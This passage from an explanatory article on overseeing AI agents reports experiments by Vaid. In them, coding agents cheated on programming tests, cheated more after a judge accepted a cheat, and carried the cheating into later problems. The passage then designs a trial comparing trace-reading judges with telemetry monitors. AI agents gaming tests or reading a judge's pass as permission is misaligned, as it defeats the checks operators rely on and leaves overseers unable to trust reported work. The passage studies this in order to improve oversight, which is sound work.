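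Warnings from honest agents worked better when the cheat was not marked accepted. With a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label and 82% when it was marked accepted. Vaid concludes that a warning has to arrive before the system accepts the work, but the experiment varied the label, not the timing of the warning, so it supports that advice only indirectly. It does give operators a reason to worry about a judge's mistakes, because agents that see a judge pass a cheat may take the verdict as permission.

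These results are good evidence that a first cheat can lead to many more of the same kind, but much weaker evidence that it leads to anything worse, because Vaid measured only cheating on programming tests. The cheating also did not always carry over to new work. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

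Vaid's experiments also didn't test whether a judge's scores predict later incidents, and neither did OpenAI's review of its training runs. To test that, someone would have to record final scores and then wait to see whether they predicted incidents.

### A test that would decide

An operator could compare the monitors by running them on the same live work. One would be a judge that reads traces, and another would use resource metrics, API metrics and security telemetry. A third would combine them, for instance by giving the judge the firewall's log along with the trace. ROME's developers did roughly this by hand to find their explanation. Separate teams would build the monitors and finalize all their rules in advance, without knowing which failures to expect.

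Each arm would be allowed the same rate of false alarms, such as one a week, counting several alerts with the same cause as one. The teams would set their thresholds on old traffic and then run the test for 12 weeks. An arm that keeps to one a week should raise about 12 false alarms in that time, and any count from 6 to 19 would be consistent with that rate. The combined monitor would also be allowed one a week in total. If each of its two halves were allowed one, it might do better only because it could raise twice as many alarms.

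The test needs both planted and natural failures. Planted failures have a known start and can include rare events such as the theft of customer records, but they may be easier to spot than natural ones. Natural failures are more realistic, but the operator must find them without using either monitor. If staff learned of bad runs mainly from the judge's flags, the judge would appear to have excellent recall. The airline could instead match every promised refund against its payment records and have people read a random sample of runs.

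The operator would also have to define when each harm occurs before the test begins. For a false refund, that might be when the customer discovers the money is missing; for stolen data, when the first record leaves the company; and for runaway spending, when the total reaches $1,000. An alarm would count only if it left enough time to respond, so a correct flag 10 minutes before the harm would be too late for a team that needs 30 minutes to act. Planted failures should do no real damage, so for those the operator would use the time when the harmful action would have taken effect.

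Using the same failures for every arm keeps the test fairly small. Suppose the judge gives a usable alarm for 50% of failures and the metrics for 35%, with both catching the same 15%. The judge alone then catches 35% and the metrics alone catch 20%. If *b* and *c* are those two shares, the number of failures needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is

*n* = 7.85 × [*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²] / (*b* − *c*)²,

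which is about 184. The two monitors together would catch 70% of failures in this example, but only with both budgets added together. On a single budget, the combined monitor would need stricter thresholds, and the test would show how much of that 70% it kept.

The operator should report the results for each kind of failure, because an overall average depends on the mix of failures chosen for planting. Suppose the judge gives a usable alarm for 70% of false reports and 20% of runaway spending, while the metrics give one for 5% of false reports and 90% of runaway spending. If 80% of the planted failures are false reports and the rest are runaway spending, the judge gives a usable alarm for 60% of all failures and the metrics for 22%. If the proportions are reversed, the judge's rate falls to 30% and the metrics' rate rises to 73%.

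Twelve weeks would probably be too short to learn whether falling quality or minor misconduct predicts serious incidents. To test falling quality, operators could pool their records, each deciding in advance how large a fall counts and how long to wait for an incident. An experiment would be a faster way to test minor misconduct. Researchers could give many teams of agents tempting tasks in a closed environment and have a judge watch for the first small violation. In a randomly chosen half of the teams, software would then stop the agent responsible and remove its work from the shared record. If serious misbehavior were just as common among the other agents in both halves, acting on the early flag would not have prevented it, even if small violations reliably came before large ones.
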